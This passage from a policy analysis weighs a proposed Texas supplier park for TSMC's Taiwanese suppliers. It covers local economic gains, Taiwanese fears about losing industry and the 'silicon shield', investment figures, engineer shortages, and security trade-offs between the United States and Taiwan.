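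Some of the money from the tenants' sales would also leave Texas. A supplier with 50 workers might sell $50 million of parts a year, pay $3.1 million in wages and import $30 million of materials. Politicians could truthfully say it made $50 million of parts in Texas, although it spent almost ten times as much on imports as on local workers. Existing American suppliers might also lose orders to the newcomers. Kung's offer to let American firms join the park would make up for those losses only if they got the same terms as the newcomers.

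### Would Taiwan lose industry and influence?

Critics in Taiwan worry that suppliers will follow TSMC abroad and take skills and investment with them. They also fear this would weaken the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan is thought to get from the world's need for its chips, which may discourage China from attacking and give the United States a reason to help if it does. If American factories could make the same chips, the United States might have less reason to defend Taiwan.

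Ma Ying-jeou, a former president from the opposition Kuomintang, made a version of this argument in March 2025, when TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States. He accused the government of handing over TSMC as a "protection fee" and called the decision a national security crisis. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office has also warned that TSMC would turn into an American company. Beijing has an interest in making Taiwanese people distrust Washington, but that does not make the worry baseless. Both were talking about TSMC, though, and the argument is much weaker for a company that makes server cables.

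The government replies that companies can expand abroad while their research stays in Taiwan. In September 2026, Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads the National Science and Technology Council, responded to reports that TSMC might build in Texas by saying that the policy of keeping the company's research and development rooted in Taiwan would never change, according to 三立新聞網's *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區* (2026).

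Huang has supported the government's view that the expansion is voluntary, saying that Taiwanese companies were growing in the United States by choice (Lee, 2026, *Jensen Huang says no need to 'point a gun' at Taiwan*). Tariffs have clearly influenced some of those choices, however. Huang's company, Nvidia, is a large customer in both places and gains from more production in either.

Taiwan is also building sites for suppliers at home. In June, construction began in Pingtung, in the far south, on what officials call the country's first semiconductor supply chain park, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung breaks ground on Taiwan's 1st semiconductor supply chain park* (2026). Work on Baipu Industrial Park in Kaohsiung followed in September. Focus Taiwan's *New Kaohsiung industrial park to bolster semiconductor sector* (2026) reported that President Lai Ching-te said the park would strengthen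 the chip industry and balance development between north and south. These projects show that the government wants suppliers to grow in Taiwan too, but not how much suppliers will invest there.

### What the investment figures suggest

TSMC has so far put most of its money into Taiwan. Its worldwide capital spending from 2021 through 2025 was about $167 billion. Taiwan's economics ministry has approved $44 billion for TSMC to invest in the United States since late 2020, about a quarter of that amount. Some of the approved money may be unspent, and TSMC has also built in Japan and Germany, but Taiwan still received the largest share.

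TSMC's plans give critics more reason for concern. If it carried out its full $265 billion American plan quickly while its spending in Taiwan stayed flat, the balance between the two countries would change a lot. Wu's promise may mean that TSMC will continue to develop each new manufacturing process in Taiwan first. It cannot mean that all of the company's research will stay there, because the plan includes a research center in Arizona.

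TSMC's proposed Texas fab, which would start operating in 2031, is consistent with that reading. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan in late 2025, so if the Texas fab opened with that process, it would be at least five years behind Taiwan. But the company's application also allows for more advanced chips, which could make the gap much smaller.

The 2025 revenue figures for Taiwan's science parks suggest that electronics assemblers, the kind of companies the park would attract first, have moved work out of Taiwan more readily than chipmakers. A chassis maker whose customers have already moved may have to choose between opening a plant in Texas and accepting fewer orders in Taiwan. Preventing it from leaving would not bring those customers back.

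The park would move only a modest amount of money. A $4 billion site and another $4 billion of tenants' equipment would equal about 3 percent of TSMC's planned American investment, and some of that money could come from American investors or lenders. The park would matter more if a supplier borrowed so much for Texas that it postponed a new production line in Taiwan. The government could check for this by asking companies that apply for loan guarantees to report their investment in both places.

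Skilled people may be harder to spare than money. Taiwan's jobless rate was only 3.34 percent in June 2026, and its student population had fallen 6.7 percent in five years, Focus Taiwan reported. If each of the park's 200 tenants sent five engineers to Texas for a few years, Taiwan would be without 1,000 engineers during that time. The country could cope with that, but a company with 20 engineers would be without a quarter of them.

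American and Taiwanese interests conflict most directly over the influence Taiwan gets from American dependence on its chips. A chemical plant that let TSMC's Phoenix fabs keep running during a blockade of Taiwan would make the United States safer, but by reducing that dependence it would also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". Making server chassis in Texas would have almost no such effect, because a chassis is useless without the chips. Taiwan's government should therefore find a park for server parts easier to justify at home than one for fab suppliers, even though fab suppliers would do more for American security.
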